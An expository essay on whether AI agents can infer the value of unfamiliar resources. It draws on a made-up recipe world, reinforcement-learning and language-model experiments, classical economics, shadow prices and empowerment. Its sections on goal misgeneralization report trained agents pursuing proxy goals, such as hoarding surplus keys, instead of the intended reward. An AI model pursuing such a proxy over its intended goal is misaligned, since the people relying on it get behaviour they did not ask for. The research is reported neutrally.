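# Whether AI systems can infer what counts as a resource in unfamiliar environments

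## What a resource is, and what inferring one would require

A resource is something an agent has reason to want because it helps the agent get other things. Money, fuel and tools are examples, and people add to the list as their circumstances change. A prisoner who doesn't smoke, for example, soon learns to save cigarettes to trade. AI systems that act in games, simulations and software also collect some things and ignore others, and they could come to do so in two ways. A system might work out what would help from the rules and goal of its environment. Or it might keep applying values it learned in training, because an item looks like, or shares a name with, something that was useful before. In familiar environments, both produce the same behaviour.

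For example, an agent in a small invented world finds 10 dax, 16 fep and some wugs. One dax and one fep make a blick, one dax and two fep make a toma, and wugs aren't used in any recipe. Nobody tells the agent this, and because the words are made up, it can't have read what a dax is worth.

Suppose the agent wants as many blicks as possible. Blicks are then its final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, and dax and fep have instrumental value as means to that goal. The pile yields ten blicks before the dax run out, leaving six fep unused. An eleventh dax would let the agent make another blick, but a seventeenth fep would not. Economists define a thing's marginal value as how much better an agent could do with one more unit of it. Here a dax has a marginal value of one blick and a fep has a marginal value of zero, even though the agent couldn't make any blicks without fep.

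Now let the agent want tomas. The same pile yields eight of them, uses up all the fep and leaves two dax over. An extra dax has become worthless, and two extra fep would buy another toma. The items and recipes are exactly as before. So "dax are valuable" is true only relative to a goal and a stock, and an agent that carries the sentence around as a fact about dax will sooner or later be wrong. (Whether an observer could pick out the resources in a world with strange physics, knowing nobody's goal, is a harder question.)

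### Agents, rewards and values

Researchers usually model an environment like this as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards, the numbers that score what happens. In the token world a state is a count of what the agent holds, an action combines some items, and the reward might be one point per blick. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. A value function gives the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy, usually with later rewards counting for less:

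$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots]$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the state with 10 dax and 16 fep has a value of 10 under the best policy. Adding a dax raises the value to 11, and adding a fep leaves it at 10. The marginal value of an item is therefore the difference between the value function at two neighbouring states. An agent whose value function was accurate for every pile and every goal could calculate every marginal value, whether or not anything inside it corresponded to the word "resource".

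Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward over the long run. What the agent learns is stored in its weights, the numbers inside a neural network. A language model agent instead starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word of a vast body of text. It acts over many steps, often using software tools and reading the results as it goes. Developers can train such agents by reinforcement learning too, but *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports that most of them still learned from expert examples at the time. This matters for inferring resources because experts rarely demonstrate what to do with a useless tool.

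Language models can also learn in context, adapting to text such as a record of their own earlier moves while their weights stay fixed. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that a fresh conversation clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged. If a model prizes dax at the start of a fresh conversation, before it has read or tried anything, the preference came from training. This is a stored value, which training fixes and an item's appearance or name triggers. A recomputed value is one that the agent works out from the rules and goal of the present environment. This distinction doesn't quite match the one between weights and context, because an agent can also reuse an old valuation from its context, as when it follows its own note to "collect dax" after the goal has changed.

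### Four abilities that can come apart

In the token world, an agent needs little evidence to recognise that an item is a means. One lucky combination of a dax and a fep shows that both matter, though ruling out wugs takes more trials. In richer environments, the agent must also recognise when it can obtain an item. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent in a game where getting a diamond typically requires tools such as a pickaxe. The researchers changed what the agent observed and recorded how its value estimate moved. After long training, the estimate differed between a diamond that was merely present and one the agent could obtain. The agent knew this game well, so the result shows that training can produce this distinction but leaves open whether the agent could make it in a new game.

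Estimating marginal value is a further step, since an agent may know that fep go into blicks and still give up too much for the seventeenth. Acting on the estimate is another step. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with two components, a critic that estimates value and an actor that chooses moves. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, the two components learned different stand-ins for the real goal. A system may therefore contain a correct valuation and still behave badly, and sensible behaviour is only weak evidence that it values things correctly.

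The last ability is dropping the estimate when the item stops being useful. The same researchers built a maze with keys and chests in which only opening a chest earned reward, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, and the researchers reversed the ratio at test time. The agents routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned nothing and the delay reduced their discounted reward. They recognised keys as worth having and were good at getting them, but they didn't stop collecting them once they had enough.

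### Why success in a familiar setting shows little

In the training mazes of Langosco and colleagues, keys were scarce, so nearly every key was worth collecting. An agent that pursued keys for their own sake would have behaved much like one that pursued chests and scored about as well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this situation in terms of a true goal and a proxy goal, a substitute that usually rewards the same behavior. A game level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one.

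Such levels never penalize a policy for following the proxy, and a few distinguishing levels may not penalize it enough for training to rule it out. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1 on each level, and training stops once a policy's average reward is within ε of the best achievable. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so it can meet this threshold if distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of the training set. In the token world, a thousand piles in which dax always run out first would make it almost impossible to tell "get dax" from "make blicks".

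Language models can also get familiar answers from text. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, note that wikis and walkthroughs describe the best strategies for popular games. A model that goes straight for the pickaxe may therefore be following a strategy it has read about, though it may also have understood the game.

### Changing the quantities or the goal

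Animal psychologists developed a test for stored values decades ago. They train a rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it wants no more, and see whether it keeps pressing when no food arrives. As *Predictive representations* (2024) recounts, rats tend to stop after moderate training, which psychologists call goal-directed behavior, and to keep pressing after extensive training, which they call habitual behavior. Schulz and Scheuber sketch a version for machines that trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, makes the outcome worthless, and then tests both without feedback, because feedback would let them relearn during the test. The experimenter can devalue the outcome by setting its reward to zero without telling the agent, or by telling the agent outright that it is now worthless. In the token world, the experimenter would only need to remove all the fep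 and see which agents still collect dax.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The agent had to cross a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. On grids with two equally short paths, it picked up the useless key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to the key would do so in roughly half. Removing the door made the agent much less likely to fetch the key, but some bias towards it remained.

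An agent that keeps collecting an item that is no longer useful is probably relying on a stored value, unless collecting it takes so little effort that it makes sense to do so just in case. An agent that stops has shown that its behaviour depends on the item's current value, but not that it could identify a resource it had never seen. It may not even have recomputed the item's value, as an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) illustrates. Agents gathered apples and could pick up shields against monsters. When tested on 200-step episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes took too many shields and too few apples, while those trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches with no monsters left, behaved almost perfectly. The second group may have learned what shields are for, or they may equally have learned a longer list of stored values, with one entry for shields when monsters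 are present and another for shields when they aren't.

### Removing the names

If a model knows only that the word "key" refers to something valuable, replacing familiar words should make it fail. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tests this on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. The study gradually replaced the terms that describe the blocks' positions, while keeping the rules and shortest solutions the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original words to 40.0% with all of those terms replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

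Stronger models lose less performance when familiar names are removed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations in 360 planning tasks with random strings. GPT-5 then solved 152 tasks, down from 205, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, down from 245. They found from Gemini's written reasoning that it recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure alone, including the box-pushing game Sokoban. But Gemini's results fell by seven tasks in each group, recognised and unrecognised, so recognition doesn't seem to explain much of its success.

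Success after renaming shows that the model didn't depend on the original names. Failure is harder to interpret, because random strings are also harder to keep track of, and a model can lose its place in a plan even when it has worked out the logic correctly. Both experiments also gave the model a complete set of rules, and it is much easier to infer that dax matter from written recipes than from the dax alone.

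### Keeping the names and changing the rules

The reverse experiment uses a game whose rules contradict what an agent has read. In one game from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), stealing a colleague's lunch gets the player promoted and hard work doesn't. The benchmark also varies the visible situation between episodes while keeping the underlying rule fixed, so a player can't succeed just by remembering which button worked. An agent that comes to value stolen lunches has learned to do so from the game, since nothing it read beforehand would recommend them.

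Persisting with the old tool is not always a mistake, however. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses a game in which a key normally opens a chest, but in a changed world never does, and some other tool works instead. A key that fails may have jammed, or the lock may have changed. If a fraction ν of locks have changed and a working key jams with probability j, then after k failures the probability of a changed lock is

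$\dfrac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,j^{k}}$

Suppose one lock in ten has been changed, and the right key jams half the time. After three failed tries, the probability that the lock has been changed is still only 47%, and after four it is 64%. It is reasonable for an agent to try the key a third or fourth time, but not a twentieth.

In *SciGame* (2026), language models had to discover scientific laws from four observations. On the tasks labeled historical, nine models averaged 58.6% success with the real laws, and all nine scored zero when the laws were counterfactual. *SciGame* suggests that familiar beliefs interfere. It also reports that four observations are enough to fit many of the real laws but not the altered ones, so part of the drop may come from too little evidence.

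A model can also fail because it never found the new rules, which doesn't show whether it could value things under them. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, separated the two problems using 70 text games with hidden rules and aims. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games unaided and 69 when given a short description of the rules and the winning condition, with no hints about strategy. Discovery was the main obstacle for that model, but models are quickly getting better at it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on another set of games without instructions, depending on how the surrounding software preserves the model's reasoning. A fair experiment on resources should therefore record what the agent believes the rules are, as well as what it collects.

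### The positions in dispute

One view is that capable models learn an abstract notion of a resource and can apply it anywhere. The natural basis for this is a world model, an agent's internal or written account of how its environment responds to actions. Ying and colleagues distinguish a model of one environment from abstract models that hold across many environments and guide the building of new models. "Things that recipes consume tend to be worth saving" would be knowledge of the abstract kind. An agent with a good world model could calculate what a dax is worth for any goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defends the claim in its title against the older idea, associated with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit model.

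On the opposing view, models learn a long list of valuations, each tied to a context, such as keys near doors or shields near monsters. A large network trained on varied data can extend its list to new cases that resemble old ones, and Ying and colleagues, who favour world models, concede that how far such pattern generalisation could go is an open empirical question. The list view works best for explaining why agents hoard surplus keys. It has more trouble accounting for Gemini's success on 231 planning tasks written in random strings, unless structural similarity counts as resemblance, in which case the two views start to converge.

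An intermediate possibility is that models learn a real procedure for working out what is useful, but need familiar cues to start it, such as a recognisable word, a recipe in the usual format, or a hint that the situation is a puzzle about making things. This would explain why performance drops without meaningful names but doesn't collapse. It also leads to a different prediction from the list view. Suppose an agent struggling in the token world is told only that some of the items are ingredients, not which ones. If it has the procedure, its choices should improve across the board. If it has only a list, the hint shouldn't help, because it doesn't identify any item the agent could look up.

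## How economics derives the value of means and their exchange rates

Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about what an agent would have to calculate to work out what is useful. They derive the value of means from the value of what they produce. Flour is valuable because people want bread, and a field is valuable because grain grows on it. Putting numbers on these values is harder, because bread takes both flour and an oven, and it isn't obvious how much of the bread's value belongs to each.

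### From products back to inputs

The Austrian economist Carl Menger, in *Principles of Economics* (1871, reprinted 2007), calls things that satisfy a need directly, such as bread, goods of first order. Flour and the baker's labour are of second order, grain and the mill of third, and the field of fourth. An item's order describes its place in a particular use and isn't a property of the item itself.

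Menger sets four conditions for a thing to be a good. Somebody must have a need, the thing must be able to help satisfy it, people must know that it can, and they must have enough control over it to use it that way. If any condition fails, the thing stops being a good, even if the thing itself has not changed. If the diseases that quinine treats disappeared, quinine would stop being a good, and so would the tools and skills that serve only to produce it. If people lost their taste for tobacco, pipes would become worthless, but tobacco land would keep some value because other crops can grow there.

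Something can stop being a good when what it must be used with is missing, just as it can when the need it serves disappears. When the American Civil War cut off Europe's main supply of cotton, mill workers in England kept their skills, but mostly nobody could use their labour. It became a good again when cotton returned.

Menger argued that the means of making a product get their value from the value the product will have once it is finished. He was opposing economists who thought that a product gets its value from whatever went into making it. He points out that a buyer of farmland cares what it will yield, not whether it was reclaimed from the sea at great expense or deposited by a river for free. Ice is worthless in winter, but equipment for making ice can be valuable that same winter because summer is coming. Part of the product's value is attributed to the use of capital during production.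 If a harvest will be worth 100 in a year, and the use of capital for that year is worth 10, the other inputs are together worth 90 today.

### Splitting the credit

Menger's follower Friedrich von Wieser, in *Natural Value* (1889), describes a hunter who has one cartridge left for his rifle when a tiger is about to spring. The rifle and the cartridge together are worth whatever the successful shot is worth, say 100. But the 100 cannot be divided between them, because each is useless without the other. Economists call this the problem of imputation.

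Menger values an amount of an input at the difference between what its owner could achieve with it and without it, assuming that everything else goes to its best use. By this rule the rifle and the cartridge are each worth 100, for a total of 200, although the shot they produce is worth only 100. Wieser therefore gives each input less credit than the loss its removal would cause, so that the shares add up to the value of the product.

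He finds the shares by looking at several products at once. If x and y together yield 100, two x and three z yield 290, and four y and five z yield 590, then x must be 40, y 60 and z 70. There have to be at least as many equations as unknowns, which is why the hunter is stuck. The same method works in the token world. If a blick scores 3 points and a toma scores 5, then

$\text{dax} + \text{fep} = 3, \qquad \text{dax} + 2\,\text{fep} = 5,$

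so a fep is worth 2 and a dax is worth 1.

These equations don't include how much of anything the agent has, so their solution is the same for ten dax as for ten thousand. Wieser recognized that abundance matters, and he gives inputs value only to the extent that they aren't available in excess. His equations are also meant to cover only the combinations that producers actually carry out, but they can't determine which combinations those should be.

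In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall values one input at a time. Builders want plasterers because people want houses. Marshall calls this a derived demand. The most builders will pay for plastering is the price of the house minus the cost of everything else in it. In the token world, a toma scores 5 and its two fep are worth 4, which leaves 1 for the dax. The subtraction only works if the price of a fep is already known. Marshall also warns that a demand curve derived this way is only reliable close to the current equilibrium.

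### Shadow prices

The modern answer is linear programming, a method for finding the best plan and all the prices together. It is called linear because both the score and the limits on it are sums of fixed amounts per unit. Koopmans (1975) recounts in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published the essentials in 1939, in a booklet on organising production. Western economists didn't learn of it until about twenty years later. By then Koopmans, the American mathematician George Dantzig and others had developed the theory independently, and Dantzig had found the simplex method, a practical way of computing solutions.

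Let b be the number of blicks and t the number of tomas. With 10 dax and 16 fep, the agent's problem is to maximise

$3b + 5t \quad \text{subject to} \quad b + t \le 10, \quad b + 2t \le 16, \quad b, t \ge 0.$

Ten blicks would score 30 and eight tomas would score 40. The best plan is 4 blicks and 6 tomas, which uses up everything and scores 42.

Now imagine a buyer who wants the whole pile and offers d points for each dax and f for each fep. The agent will refuse if it could do better by making something, so the ingredients of each product must fetch at least as much as the product scores. The cheapest offer that meets this condition solves a second problem, called the dual, which is to minimise

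$10d + 16f \quad \text{subject to} \quad d + f \ge 3, \quad d + 2f \ge 5, \quad d, f \ge 0.$

The answer is d = 1 and f = 2, and the buyer pays 10 + 32 = 42 points, exactly what the best plan scores. The two totals always agree when a best plan exists. The prices also prove that no other plan does better, because for any plan the agent could carry out,

$3b + 5t = 1\,(b + t) + 2\,(b + 2t) \le 10 + 32 = 42.$

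These are the shadow prices, the marginal values of the inputs when everything goes to its best use. With one more fep, the agent can make a toma instead of one of its blicks and gain 2 points. With one more dax, it can make two more blicks and one fewer toma, which gains 6 points and loses 5, for a net gain of 1. No recipe uses a wug, so its marginal value is 0. The exchange rate between two resources is the ratio of their marginal values, so one fep is worth two dax.

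Kantorovich (1975), in *Mathematics in Economics*, called such prices "objectively determined valuations". They are objective because they follow from the problem and not from anyone's opinion, but they hold only for that problem. If a blick scores 4 instead of 3, the best plan is still 4 blicks and 6 tomas, now for 46 points. But an extra dax is now worth 8 − 5 = 3 points and an extra fep only 5 − 4 = 1. Raising one product's score by a single point has therefore changed the exchange rate by a factor of six, from two dax per fep to a third of a dax per fep.

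An agent that carried over the belief that dax and fep matter and wugs don't would be right under both sets of scores, but it would be badly wrong if it also carried over the belief that a fep is worth two dax. Switching between these two goals therefore changes the items' exchange rates more than it changes which items are resources. More extreme goals do change which items are resources. If only blicks score, a spare fep is worth nothing, as in the first version of the token world.

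The agent's behaviour may reveal very little about these prices. With a toma at 5 points, the same plan is best for any blick score between 2.5 and 5, even though the price of a dax rises from 0 to 5 over that range and the price of a fep falls from 2.5 to 0. An observer who saw the agent make its 4 blicks and 6 tomas therefore couldn't work out the exchange rate. Offering the agent a trade would help, because giving up one dax for one fep raises the best score from 42 to 43 under the first set of scores but lowers it from 46 to 44 under the second.

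The quantity of an input can affect its value as much as the goal does. With the first scores and 20 dax, the agent's best plan is to make 16 blicks for 48 points, which leaves four dax unused. A dax is then worth 0 and a fep is worth 3. The agent should make no tomas, because the fep in one toma are worth 6 and the toma scores only 5. These values meet general conditions that Koopmans lists for a best plan: a product worth making is worth exactly as much as its inputs, no product is worth more than its inputs, and anything left over has a price of zero. The recipes and the goal are the same as before, and dax have stopped being a resource only because the agent has more of them than the best plan uses.

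### Why one price per item misleads

The table shows how both prices depend on the number of dax when the agent has 16 fep, a blick scores 3 and a toma scores 5.

| Dax held | Best plan | Points | Price of a dax | Price of a fep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 tomas | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 blicks, 6 tomas | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 16 blicks | 48 | 0 | 3 |

The falling value of a dax is an example of diminishing returns. The agent gives its first dax to the best use and later ones to worse uses. When it holds ten, each is worth 1, including the six inside tomas, because the agent would lose only one point if it lost any one of them. Wieser states the same rule for iron and coal, that every piece in a uniform stock takes its value from the least valuable use still worth making, even if that piece is put to a better use.

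The price of a fep rises as dax become plentiful because the two are complements, meaning they are worth more together. Marshall observes that many cuts of meat were almost worthless in America, where skilled cooks were rare, but fetched a good price in France, where more people could cook them. He also says that for a shortage of one input to raise its price sharply, the input must be hard to replace and a small part of the total cost, buyers must be unwilling to give up the product, and suppliers of the other inputs must be willing to accept much less. The token world is an extreme case of the last condition. When the agent drops from ten dax to six, fep become worthless and a dax is worth as much as a whole toma.

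A substitute has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent with 10 dax and 16 fep also has five wugs, and discovers that a wug can replace a fep. It can now make ten tomas for 50 points. The first four wugs add two points each and the fifth adds nothing. The discovery also changes the value of the other resources, making spare fep worthless and a dax worth 5 points. Marshall gives a historical example of such a hidden connection. English tanners once petitioned against imports of foreign iron because English ironworks burned oak charcoal, and the demand for oak kept up the supply of the bark that the tanners needed.

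An agent with a fixed price list will therefore make bad trades even if every price was correct when the list was written. At prices of 1 for a dax and 2 for a fep, each swap of one dax for one fep should gain a point. The first swap does, raising the best score to 43. The second leaves the agent with 8 dax and 18 fep and lowers the best score to 40, because the prices no longer hold after the first swap.

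For some holdings, there is no single correct price. An agent with 8 dax and 16 fep would gain one point from another dax but lose five by giving one up. Similarly, the hunter would gain nothing from a second cartridge but lose all 100 points without the first. Any split of those points between the rifle and the cartridge is valid in linear programming, which explains why Wieser's puzzle has no solution.

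Koopmans concedes a larger limitation. The theory relies on constant or diminishing returns, and it needs quite different methods when production is more efficient on a large scale. Suppose a third recipe turned twenty dax into something worth 100 points. An agent starting with ten dax would gain one point from each of the next six, nothing from the three after that, and 52 points from the twentieth. An agent that considered only the next dax would stop collecting before it had enough for the third recipe.

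### How a useless item becomes money

So far, the recipes have determined the prices. But once agents can trade, an item may be worth having even if no recipe uses it, like the non-smoking prisoner's cigarettes.

Menger, in *On the Origins of Money* (1892), starts from the difficulty of barter. One person wants what a second has, the second wants what a third has, and the third wants what the first has. No two of them can make a deal, although all three would gain from a round of exchanges. They can get out of this because some goods are easier to sell than others. Menger measures this by how much a person would lose by having to resell a good at once. A dealer in corn or cotton on an organised market might lose a few pence on the whole sum, and a dealer in cloth a noticeable percentage. The owner of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings would lose far more. He concludes that goods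 don't have fixed exchange rates even within one market at one moment, because buying and selling prices differ.

Someone who brings Sanskrit writings to market and wants bread should accept cattle for them, even with no use for cattle, because a baker is more likely to take cattle than Sanskrit writings. Goods work best for this when many people want them and they keep well and are easy to carry and divide. Each person who accepts such a good for resale makes it easier for the next person to resell, until nearly everyone accepts it. Menger thinks only a few people see the advantage at first and the others copy their success. He argues that this needs no law or agreement, and points out that no trustworthy record survives of a people establishing money by agreement.

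If the other inhabitants of the token world came to accept wugs, and one wug bought one fep, the agent with 10 dax and 16 fep should value its first few wugs at 2 points each. It could not learn this from the recipes. It would have to watch what others accept, and wugs would lose this value if others stopped accepting them. Experiments can test whether artificial agents that barter arrive at money in the same way.

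### When the goal is still open

An agent may know what it can make without yet knowing what it will want. *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans, 1962) was an early attempt at a theory of this situation. According to the proceedings of a *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, it aimed to formally express a present preference for keeping one's future preferences flexible.

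The standard model comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. A person chooses a set of options now and picks one option from the set later. Larger sets are always at least as good as smaller ones. Kreps showed that, under mild conditions, someone with such preferences chooses as if unsure of their own future tastes. The value of a set x is

$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b, s),$

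where each s is a possible future taste and U(b, s) is how good option b would be under it. The person learns their taste, takes the best option available, and values the set by adding up how well this would go under each taste.

A pile of raw materials is a set of options in this sense. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether only blicks or only tomas count, at one point each. If the agent turns its 10 dax and 16 fep into ten blicks today, it will score 5 points on average. If it makes eight tomas instead, it will average 4. If it waits, it can make whichever counts and average 9. Keeping both options is better than committing to either one, but only because the agent doesn't yet know its goal.

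The model also gives an exchange rate between dax and fep. An extra dax is worth half a point, because half of the time it adds a blick that counts, and two extra fep are worth half a point for the same reason. If blicks were three times as likely as tomas to count, a dax would be worth 0.75 points and a pair of fep 0.25. So an agent whose goal is not settled can still have exchange rates, but they depend on how likely it thinks each goal is.

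It is difficult to infer an agent's goals from its choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example with three items and a person who prefers whichever menu is longer. The person might have three possible future tastes, each with one favourite and a tie between the other two items, or three possible future tastes with no ties. Both explanations fit every choice, yet they have no taste in common. The ambiguity goes away if menus can also contain lotteries over the items, because a lottery that is worth having under one explanation may be useless under the other.

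Dekel and colleagues also drop the assumption that flexibility never hurts. People may want to limit their own options for strategic reasons, to avoid temptation, or because a long menu is hard to think about. An agent that keeps its options open by never using its raw materials scores no points.

### What a newcomer would still have to find out

Kreps's model doesn't require a known goal, but the agent still has to know what its options are. It needs the recipes to see that a pile of dax and fep keeps both blicks and tomas possible. Linear programming requires the scores as well. A newcomer to the token world has neither recipes nor scores, and learning them is most of the difficulty of inferring resources.

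Suppose the agent has discovered how to make blicks but not tomas. With 10 dax and 16 fep, it will conclude that a dax is worth 3 points and a spare fep is worth nothing. These values are correct for the one recipe it knows. When it discovers how to make tomas, the value of a dax should fall to 1 point and the value of a fep should rise to 2.

Menger allowed for this by making knowledge one of the conditions for being a good. He notes that farmers had only recently learned how different chemicals and fertilisers affect their crops. People make the opposite mistake when they value things like divining rods and love potions, which Menger calls imaginary goods, because they believe in a causal connection that doesn't exist. Economics can describe both mistakes, but shadow prices don't help anyone discover them, since prices calculated from a false recipe are as precise as those calculated from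 a true one.

Even professional planners rarely have everything the calculation requires. Kantorovich complained that the data often contained large errors or didn't exist, because nobody had needed them before. He also found it hard to choose what to maximise when consumers' wants had to be considered.

An agent that can replay the same situation could try to value a dax without learning the recipes, by adding one dax, doing its best and seeing how much the score changes. This measures the dax's marginal value directly, but only for that pile and that goal, and only if the agent already uses what it has well. Recipes take longer to learn, but an agent that knows them can recalculate every price whenever the pile or the scores change.

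Wieser thought that producers in practice do something in between. They begin with the familiar values, try moving inputs from one use to another, and correct the values that no longer fit. This is a sensible way to save effort, so an agent's reasoning should be judged by whether it corrects its stored values, not by whether it starts from them. In a new environment that resembles the old one, an agent that begins with old prices and corrects them quickly could do better than one that begins with nothing.

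Correct prices don't prove understanding either. Koopmans and Kantorovich valued them partly because a factory manager could use them to make good decisions without knowing the plan for the whole economy. Similarly, an agent with the right price list could make good small trades in dax and fep without knowing what a toma is. Changing a recipe would reveal this lack of understanding, because the agent couldn't work out from its list which prices to change.

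## Empowerment as a measure of what an agent can bring about

Empowerment is an attempt to identify what is useful without the scores that shadow prices depend on. It measures how much an agent's actions can change what the agent later observes, whether or not the changes benefit it. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv asked what sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person might have in common. Their answer was that each gives its holder more options. If so, an agent could look for resources by measuring its options, without knowing its final goal.

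*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They seem to have a quick way of judging that it is good to be prepared, without imagining their whole lives with and without a corkscrew.

### From uncertainty to capacity

Klyubin and colleagues use communication theory to measure what an agent can bring about. They treat the agent's actions as a message, the environment as a noisy channel and the agent's later observations as the message received. Counting the agent's actions wouldn't be enough, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

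The theory starts with entropy, which measures how uncertain a result S' is:

$H(S') = -\sum_{s'} p(s') \log_2 p(s').$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely results have two bits, and a certain result has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the action A reduces this uncertainty:

$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$

Suppose one button lights a red lamp and another lights a green lamp, and an agent presses each half the time. Without knowing which button it pressed, we are uncertain about the colour by one bit. Knowing the button removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between button and colour is one bit. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the colour doesn't depend on the button, the mutual information is zero.

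It is also zero if the agent only ever presses the red button, even though both buttons work perfectly. To measure what the agent could do instead of what it happens to do, Klyubin and colleagues use the channel's capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would achieve. The empowerment of a state s over n steps is

$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s),$

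where $a^n$ is a sequence of n actions and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent's sensors register at the end.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) explains why empowerment should not be calculated by assuming that the agent picks actions uniformly at random, although that would be simpler. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses uniformly, it nearly always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. But the agent can choose between two outcomes, and if it takes the last action half the time, the mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit, which is the capacity. Many resources similarly affect only a few actions. A key may change the result of one action in a hundred, and an average over random behaviour would give it almost no weight.

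Long action sequences make the problem worse. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states, one of them a trap the agent cannot leave. From one of the other states, the agent can always bring about two distinct results, and the capacity calculation gives an effective number of two. But most of the 32 five-step sequences from that state end in the trap, so choosing uniformly among them gives an effective number of only 1.14.

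### Computing it

When the rules are deterministic, the agent can make every reachable result equally likely, and empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of results it can tell apart. When they are partly random, researchers usually use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences and measures how distinctive the results of each one are,

$d_k(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a) \ln \dfrac{p(s' \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(s' \mid a')\, p_k(a')}.$

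It then multiplies each sequence's probability by $e^{d_k(a)}$, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the example with 100 actions, one round is enough. It multiplies the odd action's probability by 100 and each of the others by 1/0.99, and after rescaling the odd action has a probability of one half.

The number of possible action sequences makes empowerment hard to compute. Twelve actions over 15 steps give about 15 quadrillion sequences, and the work in the version that Jung and colleagues use grows with the square of that number. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes an earlier attempt at a problem of this size, which evaluated a random sample of sequences. If the agent could gain a lot by crossing a bridge, only a few sequences might cross it, and the sample could miss the gain entirely. This is a serious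 weakness for finding resources, because bridges and keys help only after the right sequence of moves.

Salge and colleagues describe a more selective method that keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most and extends those into longer ones. For continuous quantities such as a robot's position, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) lists sampling and a faster approximation that treats the environment as linear with Gaussian noise. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) proposes a replacement for Blahut–Arimoto, which is too slow for a robot that must decide as it moves.

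Empowerment often gives sensible results in small worlds. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi on a five-by-five grid. It was higher near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination, because the taxi could do something there that it couldn't do elsewhere. A taxi driver would want to go to the same places, although the calculation included no fares. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) put an agent at the bottom of a hallway and a key at the top, which gave access to otherwise closed parts of the grid. An agent that moved towards states of higher empowerment fetched the key and carried it to the middle of the room, where it could reach the most places.

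So empowerment can single out a useful item without a goal, but calculating it requires rules, known or estimated, for what each action leads to. Jung and colleagues also tested agents that started with no knowledge of the rules and calculated empowerment from a model they learned along the way. How well such an agent judges items depends on its model. If it hadn't discovered tomas, it would see no use for another fep, just as when it calculated prices.

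### Counting bundles in the token world

Now suppose the agent knows both recipes and has 10 dax, 16 fep and unlimited time. Each final state corresponds to a bundle of blicks and tomas that the agent can make from the pile. There are 60 such bundles, including the empty one, so its empowerment is log₂ 60, or 5.91 bits.

| Pile | Possible bundles | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dax, 16 fep | 60 | 5.91 |
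| 11 dax, 16 fep | 66 | 6.04 |
| 10 dax, 17 fep | 62 | 5.95 |

One more dax adds 0.137 bits of empowerment and one more fep adds 0.047, so by this measure a dax is worth almost three fep. In the price calculation, where a blick was worth 3 points and a toma 5, a fep was worth two dax.

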